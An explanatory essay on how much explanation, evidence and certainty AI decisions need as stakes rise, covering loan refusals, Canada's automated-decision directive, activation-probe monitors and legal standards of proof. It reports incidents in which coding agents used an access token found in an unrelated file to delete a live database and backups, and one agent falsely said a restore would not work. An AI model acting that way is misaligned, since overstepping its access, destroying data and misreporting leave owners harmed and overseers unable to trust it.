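# How much explanation an AI decision needs: matching reasons, evidence and checks to the stakes

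## What it means for an explanation to match the stakes

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of how or why it was made. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) trace the demand for such accounts to the expert systems of early AI research. The demand has grown as AI systems have come into use in lending, medicine and the running of computer networks. How much explanation a decision needs depends largely on the stakes, meaning the size of the harm or loss to everyone affected if the decision is wrong. It is less obvious what should increase with the stakes and who should receive the explanation.

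### Three decisions

Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, use a Netflix recommendation as their example of a low-stakes decision, since the viewer may be dissatisfied but nobody comes to harm. The service therefore needs to offer little justification. A line such as "because you watched three other heist films" helps the viewer choose, and a viewer who dislikes the film can switch it off. Sheh and Monteath even hold that where the aim is a good user experience, an explanation the user will readily accept may be better than the true one, provided it plausibly fits what the system does. Applying that standard to a loan decision would be alarming.

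Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of an automated credit score. The applicant loses the money and perhaps the home it would have paid for. They need to know which facts counted, whether the bank had those facts right, why they justify refusal, and what would change the decision. They need this explanation after the refusal, when there is a decision to contest, and European law gives borrowers a right to some of it. Before the bank starts using the scoring system, its risk staff and its supervisor need evidence that the scores predict repayment and do not discriminate.

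Suppose an AI agent, a system that runs commands on a computer by itself, is about to delete a company's only copy of its database. A similar case happened on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, gives the details in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched login credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to the hosting company, Railway. In nine seconds, the command deleted the live database and the backups stored alongside it. The newest backup Crane could restore at the time was three months old, and the next morning rental firms had no record of customers who came to collect cars. Tom's Hardware's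 *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss, of a finished television season.

In such a case, the agent has to justify the deletion before it acts, to someone with the authority to refuse. It would have to show that this is the right database, that nobody needs it or a working copy exists elsewhere, and that the owner wants it deleted. How certain it must be depends on how the harm of a wrong deletion compares with the harm of holding back, a comparison that decision theory expresses as a formula. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes systems whose outputs a person can override from systems in which certain actions cannot run until a person has approved them. The ability to override is little help when a deletion takes nine seconds, because a person has almost no time to intervene.

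The PocketOS agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a language model. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model becomes an agent when software connects it to tools and returns the result of each action so that it can choose the next one. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes these "reasoning systems" as solving problems by breaking them into smaller steps. A trace looks like an explanation, but it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. Models gain much of their skill at working through problems this way from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates the attempts,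 and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

### Explanation and justification

People who ask why a decision was made may want an explanation of what led to it, or a justification, which gives reasons and evidence that the decision is right or at least acceptable. Tim Miller notes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that a justification need not describe the actual process behind the decision.

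An accurate explanation of a decision may not justify it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a refused loan in which the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards the credit model's rejection. Even if true, that doesn't justify the refusal, and if anything it could help the applicant bring a discrimination claim. Górski points out that the parties to a court case want the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not an account of the judge's neuron firings. Górski concludes that banks should give borrowers the same kind of reasons, and that technical accounts of a scoring model mostly fail to do so.

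Doctors seem to want something similar. Ferreira and Monteiro discuss CheXplain, an experimental system that helps physicians read chest X-rays. Its designers found that an explanation of how the software processed the image was often less useful to physicians than outside information, such as how common a diagnosis is, the patient's history, or a contrasting image from another patient.

But the applicant needs an explanation as well as a justification. A bank could write a fluent and legally sound justification for a refusal that its model based on the applicant's postcode as a proxy for race. Only an explanation would reveal this, and Górski concedes that technical explanations have this use.

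Some legal writers distinguish explanation from justification differently. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which also includes reasons why the decision is right and just. This suits courts, whose stated reasons both explain and justify their decisions. It fits AI less well, because one can sometimes prove that a machine's answer is correct without knowing how the machine found it.

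A good track record is also a kind of justification, but mainly for using the system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that accuracy across a population cannot by itself justify a decision about an individual. If a bank's scores are right for 95 people in every 100, the bank has a good reason to use them, but an applicant who is refused still can't tell whether they are among the other five.

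### Depth, evidence and verifiability

"More explanation" can mean more depth, so that the account gives more of the reasoning; more evidence, so that each claim has better support; or more verifiability, so that someone other than the decision-maker can check the account with reasonable effort. These often don't increase together.

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent's reply went through the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. "I didn't verify," it wrote. The explanation was detailed, but it came too late to be of use. Its claim that deleting a database volume is the most irreversible action possible also didn't hold up. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company, which keeps separate offsite backups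 against disasters, later recovered the data.

Fortune (2025) reported a similar, earlier case in which an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, then read in the agent's output that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. The statement was confident but false, and it concerned what Lemkin most needed to know. Trying a restore was a far better way to test it than questioning the agent further.

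A detailed, accurate explanation can still be useless. Sheh and Monteath point out that printing out all the weights and activations of a neural network, the numbers that determine its output, would give a complete record of the decision process that no one could understand. A loan applicant is more likely to get a short list of factors, which tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate after the decision. That list is readable, but the evidence behind it is often weak. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that nobody can deduce anything from such a list unless the developer vouches that the model's decision rule is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar cases.

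At the other extreme, a very short document can settle a question completely. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019), in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, recount the history of LEDA, a software library for problems about networks. An early LEDA program for testing whether a network is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without lines crossing, gave wrong answers for some networks. From about 1995 the library's developers rewrote their programs so that each answer came with a certificate, a small piece of evidence that lets the user check the answer without reading or trusting the program. The certificate for a planar network is a layout without crossings, and for any other network it is a part of the network with a pattern known to make such a layout impossible.

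Another LEDA program finds the largest possible set of pairs of linked nodes in a network, with no node in more than one pair. Its certificate gives each node a numerical label and leaves out how the program searched. Every link must either touch a node labelled 1 or join two nodes that share a label of 2 or more. If n₁ nodes are labelled 1, they can take part in at most n₁ pairs. The nᵢ nodes that share a higher label i can form at most ⌊nᵢ/2⌋ pairs among themselves (nᵢ/2 rounded down). So no solution can contain more than n₁ + Σ⌊nᵢ/2⌋ pairs, and a solution with that many is the largest possible. For example, if three nodes all link to one another, the program labels all three 2, and the limit is ⌊3/2⌋ = 1 pair.

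Even this depends on the checking being sound. When researchers later tried to verify LEDA's short checking program for pairs, they found that it never tested whether the pairs in the answer were links in the original network, because its programmers had assumed they were.

A loan refusal cannot come with such a certificate, because there is no formal definition of a borrower who deserves credit. The deletion falls somewhere in between. An engineer can check whether a working copy exists by restoring it, and a successful restore is stronger evidence than any written explanation of why the deletion is safe. The data's owner has to decide whether the company still wants the data.

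### Three audiences

What an explanation must contain depends mostly on what its recipient can do about the decision. A loan applicant, who is affected by the decision, can correct a wrong figure or contest the refusal. A loan officer, who relies on the system's score, can accept it or set it aside. An auditor or regulator, who reviews the whole system, can require the bank to change the model or stop using it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) similarly distinguishes decision-makers, who need explanations to trust a system to the right degree, from affected people, who need them to seek recourse. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) gives a finer division into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators.

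An explanation that serves one audience can mislead another. Górski describes a model that gives income half the weight across all applicants, although credit history decided the outcome in one particular case. The overall figure is useful to a developer, but it would lead that applicant to work on income instead of credit history. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of explanation: what influenced an outcome, why the standard is just, how to correct or review the result, and who approved and supervises it. It warns that having one of these does not supply the rest.

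Sometimes the people with the most to lose cannot be the audience for an explanation. The customers who turned up for their rental cars had probably never heard of PocketOS, and no one could have consulted them in the nine seconds available. In practice, the owner of the data or whoever decides what the agent may do unsupervised has to demand the evidence on their behalf.

### Why not demand the maximum everywhere

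Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that society asks for explanations selectively, when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when there is some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and when there is reason to suspect an error. These conditions trade off, so less suspicion is needed when the injury is serious. They fit the refused loan well but the deletion less well, since they mostly describe how people look back at a decision and assign blame. An owner who waits for signs of error before asking anything may already have lost the database.

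Explanations take time and effort. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would also see fewer patients, so the profession asks this only of new graduates, not of experienced doctors. A doctor can usually reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis if a dispute arises, but an AI system keeps no record of its decisions unless its designers build one in. The designers therefore have to choose in advance which decisions are worth the engineering and storage, and the expense is hardest on small companies.

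Delay is also a drawback, and how serious it is depends on the decision. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it. Abdelwahab sums up the policy as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A two-day wait is a minor inconvenience when deleting unwanted data but would be absurd for a patient in an emergency ward. *What are the contextual factors?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, includes urgency among the five factors that affect which explanations people find useful.

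Readers are also limited in what they can understand. Górski notes that people who ask for an explanation tend to get too little, such as a bare statement that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights unrelated to their situation. Even trained professionals struggle with unfamiliar formats. When researchers showed lawyers passages in which a tool had highlighted the words that mattered most to its classification, the lawyers were unsure what to make of them, and more of the same material would not have helped.

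The most serious objection is that demanding an explanation can keep a useful system out of service and deprive people of its benefits. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that designers may have to reject a solution because no one can reduce it to factors a human understands, even if it makes fewer errors than the one they can explain. Patients who die for lack of a better diagnostic tool count toward the stakes as much as patients the tool harms. In such cases, Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept other kinds of support. People trust encryption because of mathematical proofs, and an automatic landing system could be justified by having fewer safety incidents than human pilots, without an explanation of any single landing. They write that such statistical evidence suits problems where "we can wait to see some negative outcomes happen", which rules out decisions where even one failure is unacceptable,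 such as those that could destroy a company's only copy of its database.

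## Rating the stakes of a decision

A rule that requires more justification for higher-stakes decisions only works if someone has rated the stakes beforehand. The rating depends on how much a wrong decision would harm one person, how many people it would affect, and how vulnerable they are. A month without income is an annoyance to someone with savings but may mean eviction for someone without. The rating also depends on duration, which is how long the harm lasts if nobody steps in, and reversibility, which is how far anyone can undo or compensate for it. A wrongly suspended benefit may go unpaid for months and still be easy to restore, while the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and could have been permanent.

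These don't always rise together, so a rating needs some way of combining them. Canada's federal government does it with a questionnaire.

### From answers to a level

Canadian departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The current form has 65 questions about risk, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. Each answer can add points, up to a total of 169. The system is rated Level I if it scores up to 25 per cent of that maximum, Level II up to 50 per cent, Level III up to 75 per cent and Level IV above 75 per cent.

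The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the questionnaire supports, describes the levels partly by how long effects last. Level I decisions often have "reversible and brief" effects. Effects are likely reversible and short-term at Level II, ongoing at Level III, where they can be difficult to reverse, and "irreversible and perpetual" at Level IV.

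The points match this description only loosely. Questions about impact, which cover rights, dignity, health, economic interests, the environment, duration and reversibility, carry at most 52 points. Questions about data carry 55. The other 62 points are for the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Many of these questions, such as whether the algorithm keeps learning in use, are about how likely a system is to go wrong and have little to do with how bad an error would be.

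The score mixes stakes with the chance of error, which can produce odd results. A system with the maximum points for impact and none elsewhere would score 31 per cent, which is Level II, while a system with no points for impact and the maximum elsewhere would score 69 per cent, which is Level III. Neither case is likely in practice, but no system can reach Level III on the severity of its effects alone, even if they are permanent.

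Another 41 questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 points available for these, its risk score drops by 15 per cent; otherwise the score stays the same. IRCC (2023), Canada's immigration department, reported 52 points for risk and 35 for mitigation in one assessment, so it got no deduction and the system stayed at Level II.

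### What each level requires

The level then fixes the department's duties. In the 2023 version of the directive, the main ones are:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | General account of common results, published | Individual explanation with each refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published details of the system | As Level III |
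| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

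Impact rises in three steps from Level I to Level IV, but the explanation owed to the individual increases only once. The Secretariat's papers differ on where that increase falls. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), its draft for the directive's fourth review, appears to start the individual explanation at Level II. Its slides for the same review, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), label that duty "Level 3, 4". On either reading, a person turned down by a Level IV system gets no more detailed an explanation than a person at Level III. Level IV does add checks before anyone applies, with a second expert and a higher authority to approve the system.

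Staff training is the only duty in the table that increases at every level, and the draft would reduce it to two grades. The draft would also require notice at Level I and approval by an assistant deputy minister, a senior official, at Levels I and II. It would remove departments' option to publish a system's specifications in a journal instead of getting expert review, because a journal's referees were unlikely to cover both the technical and the ethical questions.

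The directive seems to have changed again since then. The clause numbers cited on the assessment tool's page, dated May 2026, match neither the 2023 text nor the draft. According to that page, higher levels still require more demanding types of peer review and more human involvement, but a department cannot safely rely on the 2023 details.

### Scoring the refused loan

Suppose the bank in the loan example were a federal department running a loan programme. Its system would fall under the directive even if it only produced a score and a loan officer made the decision, because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any score that an officer sees while deciding.

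Suppose the department's answers score 10 points for the project, 8 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 4 for the type of decision, 24 for impact and 33 for data. (These figures are invented.) The total is 88, or 52 per cent, which makes the system Level III. Under the 2023 duties, an officer must make the final decision on each loan, the deputy head must approve the system, and one expert must review it.

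If the department improves its record-keeping, privacy safeguards and appeals process enough to earn 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the 80 per cent threshold, the system's score falls to 74.8, or 44 per cent, and it drops to Level II. It may then refuse loans with no officer involved. The applicant can still lose as much as before, so the level no longer describes the stakes, though better safeguards may well justify a lighter regime.

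If the duty does start at Level II, the applicant would get much the same explanation for the refusal at either level. Under the 2024 draft, the applicant would learn the principal factors, including how the system scored or weighted them, and how officers used the result. The draft describes this as informing the client of the "reason or justification" for the decision. That wording does not separate explanation from justification, which Górski's example of the 55-year-old applicant distinguishes. The draft also does not mention what the applicant could change to get a different decision.

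### Rating one conversation at a time

The Canadian scheme rates a system once for everyone it will deal with, so the same rating applies to an applicant who stands to lose a home and one who wants a second car. A single rating is even less informative for a general-purpose chatbot, which may help with dinner plans in one conversation and a drug dose in the next.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried to rate each conversation automatically. A probe is a very small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model processes text. The researchers used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The probe they settled on learns to score how strongly each word or word fragment suggests high stakes, and how much weight to give that score. The weighted average is the score for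 the whole text.

For training data, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, invent situations with high and low stakes and write user messages for each, in varied tones, lengths and languages. They removed examples in which a single word, such as "minor", revealed the stakes. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts, chatbot conversations and requests to software tools. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers checked some of the labels by hand.

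They compared the probes with language models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They simply asked some of these models to judge the stakes, and trained others on the same synthetic examples. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes text scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes did about as well as medium-sized models, though the largest models did better. But the probes needed only about a millionth of the computation, because the chatbot had already produced the activations while answering.

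A detector can score well on average and still perform poorly in use. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1 per cent of low-stakes texts, their best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55 per cent. Half of the test texts were high-stakes, but the share would probably be far smaller in ordinary use. If it were 1 in 100, then in 10,000 conversations the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and raise 99 false alarms, so about seven in ten of its flags would be wrong.

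That is tolerable if a flag only triggers a closer look. The researchers therefore propose using the probe as a first filter and sending its least certain cases to a larger model. With this filter, one trained language model did as well processing only 40 per cent of the texts as it did processing all of them alone. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used also helped noticeably.

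The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it once the researchers removed the word "emergency". Dangerous requests scored lower when they were accompanied by jokes or placed after a request for a Barcelona itinerary. The researchers had discarded every text that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes, so the accuracy figures cover only the clear cases and not the middle of the scale, where it is hardest to decide how much scrutiny to apply.

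A probe can also use only the text the model has read, so it may rate a high-stakes action as routine if that text doesn't show the stakes. The PocketOS agent similarly treated its deletion as routine.

### Who fills in the form

The Canadian questionnaire has a similar problem with missing information. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for questions about mitigation, but for questions about risk it means a department can get a lower rating by knowing less about its system.

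The department that answers the questions also wants to use the system, so it has a reason to answer favourably. Outside reviewers are the main check. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to confirm the level first by comparing the answers with the documents, and to continue only once the department has dealt with any discrepancies that call for a new assessment. But Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that wrongly rates its system at Level I avoids the review most likely to catch the error. The department also chooses its reviewers and may pay them, although the guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends outside experts.

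Departments have to publish their assessments, so journalists or advocacy groups can question a low rating. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed a more formal process that lets the public comment on an agency's self-assessment and then challenge it. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* provide for an expert audit and a supervisory authority. They also list some systems that always need an assessment and others that don't. Fixed lists, which the EU AI Act also uses for its high-risk categories, leave the deployer less room to argue a rating down, but they can miss a dangerous use that nobody thought to list.

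Even an honest rating doesn't settle what a department must do to meet its duties. For example, a department may know that it owes a "meaningful explanation" but not what counts as one. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments had asked what standard they needed to meet and that nobody had developed one, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

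### Levels or a continuous scale

A system with 84 points is at Level II and one with 87 is at Level III. That three-point difference determines whether a person must make every final decision, though a questionnaire can't plausibly measure the stakes that finely. It also gives a department just above the line an incentive to lower its score by three points. Yet a system's score can rise from 26 to 50 per cent without adding any new duty.

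A continuous scale would avoid sudden jumps in requirements, but many duties come in whole units. A person either makes the final decision or doesn't, and a department consults a whole number of experts. Similarly, anyone who uses a probe's continuous score to route conversations still has to choose a cut-off. Levels are also easier to audit, which is probably one reason engineers grade safety-critical software by integrity levels. Other requirements can rise smoothly, such as the share of decisions that an auditor samples or how sure the system must be before it acts without a person. The sensible arrangement is to use levels for duties that come in whole units and a sliding scale for the rest, and to have someone independent look at any score close to a boundary.

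### Small harms, many times over

Suppose a benefits office sends 10 million automated letters a year, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and each wrong letter makes the recipient spend an hour on the phone. That is 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work. A loan programme that makes 500 decisions a year and gets 2 per cent wrong harms only ten people, but some of them may lose their homes.

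Whether the letters or the loans have higher stakes depends on what the rating is for. Someone who gets a wrong letter needs one line of explanation and a quick way to get it corrected, because a longer explanation would only waste more of their time. The case for launching the letter system should still be thorough, since halving its error rate would save 50,000 hours a year. Each loan applicant needs full reasons. It would make sense to rate the single decision when choosing what to tell the person, and the whole system when deciding what evidence to require before launch. The Canadian scheme uses one level for both. Its published list of risk areas doesn't mention the number of people affected, and high volume appears only as a reason to review an assessment more often.

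Simply adding up harms also has problems. Many people would deny that any number of hours on the phone equals the loss of a home, and philosophers have not settled whether small harms to many can outweigh a grave harm to a few. The total also doesn't show who is harmed. Software repeats its mistakes, so the 100,000 wrong letters may keep going to the same kinds of household, which may also be dealing with several such systems at once. The Secretariat's 2024 slides do mention cumulative effects on individuals and communities, in a proposal on which uses of AI the government should rule out.

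### The same outcome, valued differently

People also disagree about how bad an outcome is. McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels sometimes matched those of human annotators more closely than the annotators' labels matched one another, and that their probes did worse on datasets where people disagreed more. They acknowledge that a probe trained on one model's labels may just learn to reproduce how that model rates seriousness.

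In the Canadian questionnaire, consultation counts only towards mitigation, where it is worth 10 of the 77 points. A department can earn these points by consulting people, but the scoring gives those people no say in how heavily a harm should weigh. The Secretariat proposed asking which groups a system will affect most and whether going without the system would harm anyone. Rating a system by its effect on the worst-affected group rather than on the typical client would be more cautious, but it would move many ordinary systems up a level.

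A rating set in advance can't account for some personal differences between applicants. If a visa arrives two weeks late, one applicant may miss a holiday and another may miss the chance to see a dying parent. The department rated the system before either applied, so the second applicant needs a way to tell an officer about the parent, and the officer needs the authority to treat the case as more serious than its assigned level.

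## How sure a decision-maker must be

Rating the stakes of a decision leaves open how strong the case for it must be. Courts have long dealt with this question because they must reach verdicts without being certain of the facts. The standard of proof is how strong the case must be before a court accepts a claim. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the case falls short, although many writers use "burden of proof" for both.

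Vars (2010), in *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof*, uses the O.J. Simpson trials to show how much the standard of proof can matter. A criminal jury, which could convict only if convinced beyond a reasonable doubt, acquitted Simpson of killing Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman. A civil jury, which only had to think it more likely than not that he did it, later held him liable for their deaths. Both verdicts make sense if he probably did it but some reasonable doubt remained.

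### Three standards of proof

American law has three main standards of proof. Most civil claims need a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than false. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Clear and convincing evidence falls between the two. Allen and Stein write in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* that courts often require it for accusations of fraud in civil suits, and before deporting someone, confining them to a mental institution or removing their parental rights.

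*On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 1996) translates the three standards into probabilities of 51, 75 and 95 per cent, and describes the last two as rough. In a survey that Vars cites, 170 federal judges put clear and convincing evidence at 75 per cent on average, which gives the middle figure some support.

Courts can require more certainty than a statute does because of what a person stands to lose. New York once let its family courts find on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that a child had committed a crime. In 1970, in a case that arose from that rule, *In re Winship*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up the crime (cited in Buisman, 2024, *Minnesota Law Review*).

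Disputes over wills show why the burden of proof is a separate matter from the standard of proof. According to Vars, whoever presents a will in New York must prove that its maker was of sound mind, while in most states the challenger must prove that the maker was not. The standard is usually a preponderance of the evidence in both cases, so who bears the burden matters most when the evidence is thin or evenly balanced. Software designers face a similar choice. An agent that deletes data unless it finds a reason not to will behave very differently from one that deletes only when it finds a reason to, even if both have the same evidence.

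### From costs to a threshold

In 1968 the American law professor John Kaplan used decision theory to work out how high a standard of proof should be. The result is a confidence threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which acting is better than not acting.

Let p be the probability that the facts justify acting, for example that the defendant is guilty or that nobody needs the database. Acting when the facts don't justify it is a false positive, with cost C_FP. Failing to act when they do is a false negative, with cost C_FN. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

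- The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- The expected cost of not acting is p × C_FN.

Acting is at least as good as not acting when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), and so:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Kaplan took this to mean that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, which gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91 per cent. Other writers proposed other ratios, several of which Schauer and Zeckhauser and Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, have collected. Read the same way, they give these thresholds:

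| How many times worse a false conviction is | Threshold | Source of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | Voltaire |
| 5 | 83% | Matthew Hale |
| 10 | 91% | William Blackstone |
| 20 | 95% | John Fortescue |
| 100 | 99% | Benjamin Franklin |

The same calculation works outside a courtroom. Suppose that leaving an unwanted database in place costs a company $50 in storage fees, and that deleting one it needs costs $500,000. An agent should delete the database only if it is at least 500,000/500,050, or about 99.99 per cent, sure that nobody needs the data. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, notes that such a figure would be prohibitive in most trials. That level of certainty is more realistic for a database, because an engineer can test a backup.

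For the loan, suppose the bank loses $10,000 if a borrower defaults and forgoes $1,000 in profit if it refuses someone who would have repaid. If it considers only its own money, it should lend when repayment is at least 91 per cent likely. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant $4,000, counting that loss lowers the threshold to 10,000/15,000, or 67 per cent. Many applicants fall between those two figures, so whether they should get a loan depends on whose losses are counted.

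Jellema explains that a threshold for conviction can't guarantee any particular ratio of false acquittals to false convictions, because the ratio also depends on how many defendants are guilty, how good the evidence is and how well juries assess it. If every defendant were guilty, there would be no false convictions under any standard. People therefore misread Blackstone's ratio when they take it, as they often do, as a forecast that courts will acquit ten guilty people for each innocent person they convict. Vars adds that anyone choosing a standard for a whole class of cases needs to know about all three factors as well as the harm each kind of error does.

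### Counting correct decisions

Kaplan's formula ignores the value of getting a decision right. In 1971 Laurence Tribe, another law professor, objected that a trial has four possible outcomes and that all of them should count. Write U for the value, or utility, of each outcome: a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a true negative (TN) or a false negative (FN). Acting is better on average when

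p × U_TP + (1 − p) × U_FP ≥ p × U_FN + (1 − p) × U_TN

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p* = (U_TN − U_FP) / ((U_TP − U_FN) + (U_TN − U_FP))

Erik Lillquist, a legal scholar, tried this with a value of 0 for acquitting an innocent person, 1 for convicting a guilty one, −1 for a false acquittal and −10 for a false conviction. The top of the fraction is 0 − (−10) = 10, and the bottom is (1 − (−1)) + 10 = 12. The threshold is therefore 10/12, or 83 per cent, although a false conviction is still ten times as bad as a false acquittal.

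According to Jellema, Larry Laudan and Harry Saunders found that proposals which all accepted the ten-to-one ratio gave thresholds from 55 to 95 per cent, depending on how they valued correct verdicts. If Lillquist's values for the two errors stay the same but a true conviction is valued at 7, perhaps because it takes a dangerous person off the streets, the threshold drops to 10/18, or 56 per cent. If a true conviction is instead valued at 0 and a true acquittal at 9, the threshold rises to 19/20, or 95 per cent.

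The ratio between the two errors means very little by itself. Subtracting 10 from all four of Lillquist's values changes the errors to −11 and −20, so their ratio falls from ten to one to less than two to one, yet the threshold is still 83 per cent. The threshold depends only on how much worse each wrong decision is than the right one would have been in the same circumstances. Schauer and Zeckhauser therefore argue that a proper measure of regret already captures everything relevant. If C_FP stands for U_TN − U_FP, and C_FN for U_TP − U_FN, the longer formula becomes Kaplan's. In Lillquist's example, the regrets are 10 for a false positive and 2 for a false negative.

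Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, defends counting only errors. He holds that a judge should aim to give people what they deserve and avoid undeserved punishment, which makes the two kinds of correct verdict equally good. The argument works if one accepts that account of justice, but it is less convincing for medical treatment, where curing a sick patient is worth far more than correctly leaving a healthy one untreated.

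### Penalties for wrong answers

Declining to answer or act, or passing the decision to someone else, is called abstention. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer, deducts L points for a wrong one and gives 0 for no answer. Someone who is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p) × L points from answering. This is at least 0 when

p ≥ L / (1 + L)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, answering is worthwhile above a threshold of 50 per cent confidence. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 per cent, 9 to 90 per cent and 99 to 99 per cent. With no penalty, guessing is always worthwhile. Günther's threshold for a criminal verdict has the same form, with the severity of the undeserved punishment in place of L. Researchers have put such penalties into the instructions they give language models and into the rewards they use to train them.

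The threshold is useful only if the decision-maker's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the decision-maker is right. Suppose the penalty is 9 and a model assigns 95 per cent confidence to answers of which only 80 per cent are right. Its confidence clears the 90 per cent threshold every time, but it loses an average of one point per answer (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it would do better not to answer.

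Abstaining can also do harm, since a patient whose doctor can't decide on a dose is still ill. If abstaining loses a points, the threshold becomes (L − a) / (1 + L). With a penalty of 9 for a wrong decision and 2 for abstaining, a decision-maker should act when 70 per cent sure instead of 90. Someone who can decide later has another reason to abstain now, because better evidence may arrive.

### Whether graver cases need more proof

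Kaplow argues that high stakes alone can't justify the high criminal standard of proof, though people commonly cite them, because multiplying the harms on both sides by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. If wrongly acting does 10 units of harm and wrongly holding back does 5, the threshold for acting is 67 per cent confidence, and it is still 67 per cent if the harms are 10 million and 5 million. Higher stakes call for more confidence only when the harm from wrongly acting grows faster than the harm from wrongly holding back. They do justify spending more to get the decision right, whatever the threshold.

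In criminal law this leads to an argument for demanding less proof in some of the gravest cases. Ross (2023), in *Criminal Proof*, explains that a mistaken acquittal is also much worse for murder than for littering. Lillquist gives the example of terrorists, whose release could lead to many deaths, while the law limits the punishment for anyone convicted. As crimes become more serious, the harm of a wrong acquittal can therefore keep growing after the harm of a wrong conviction has stopped growing. Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, proposes a lower standard of proof for serial offenders, because they are more likely to offend again if acquitted.

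Ross finds it unacceptable that a court might convict someone of murder on weaker evidence than it needs for petty theft, and concludes that courts should not set a standard of proof by adding up consequences in this way. He proposes a demanding standard for every crime, rising with the severity of the punishment. Günther reaches a similar result using decision theory, by fixing the harm of a false acquittal and letting only the harm of undeserved punishment vary. If every three years in prison count as one unit of severity, a 30-year sentence for murder has a severity of 10 and a threshold of 91 per cent, while a four-year sentence for shoplifting has a threshold of only 57 per cent.

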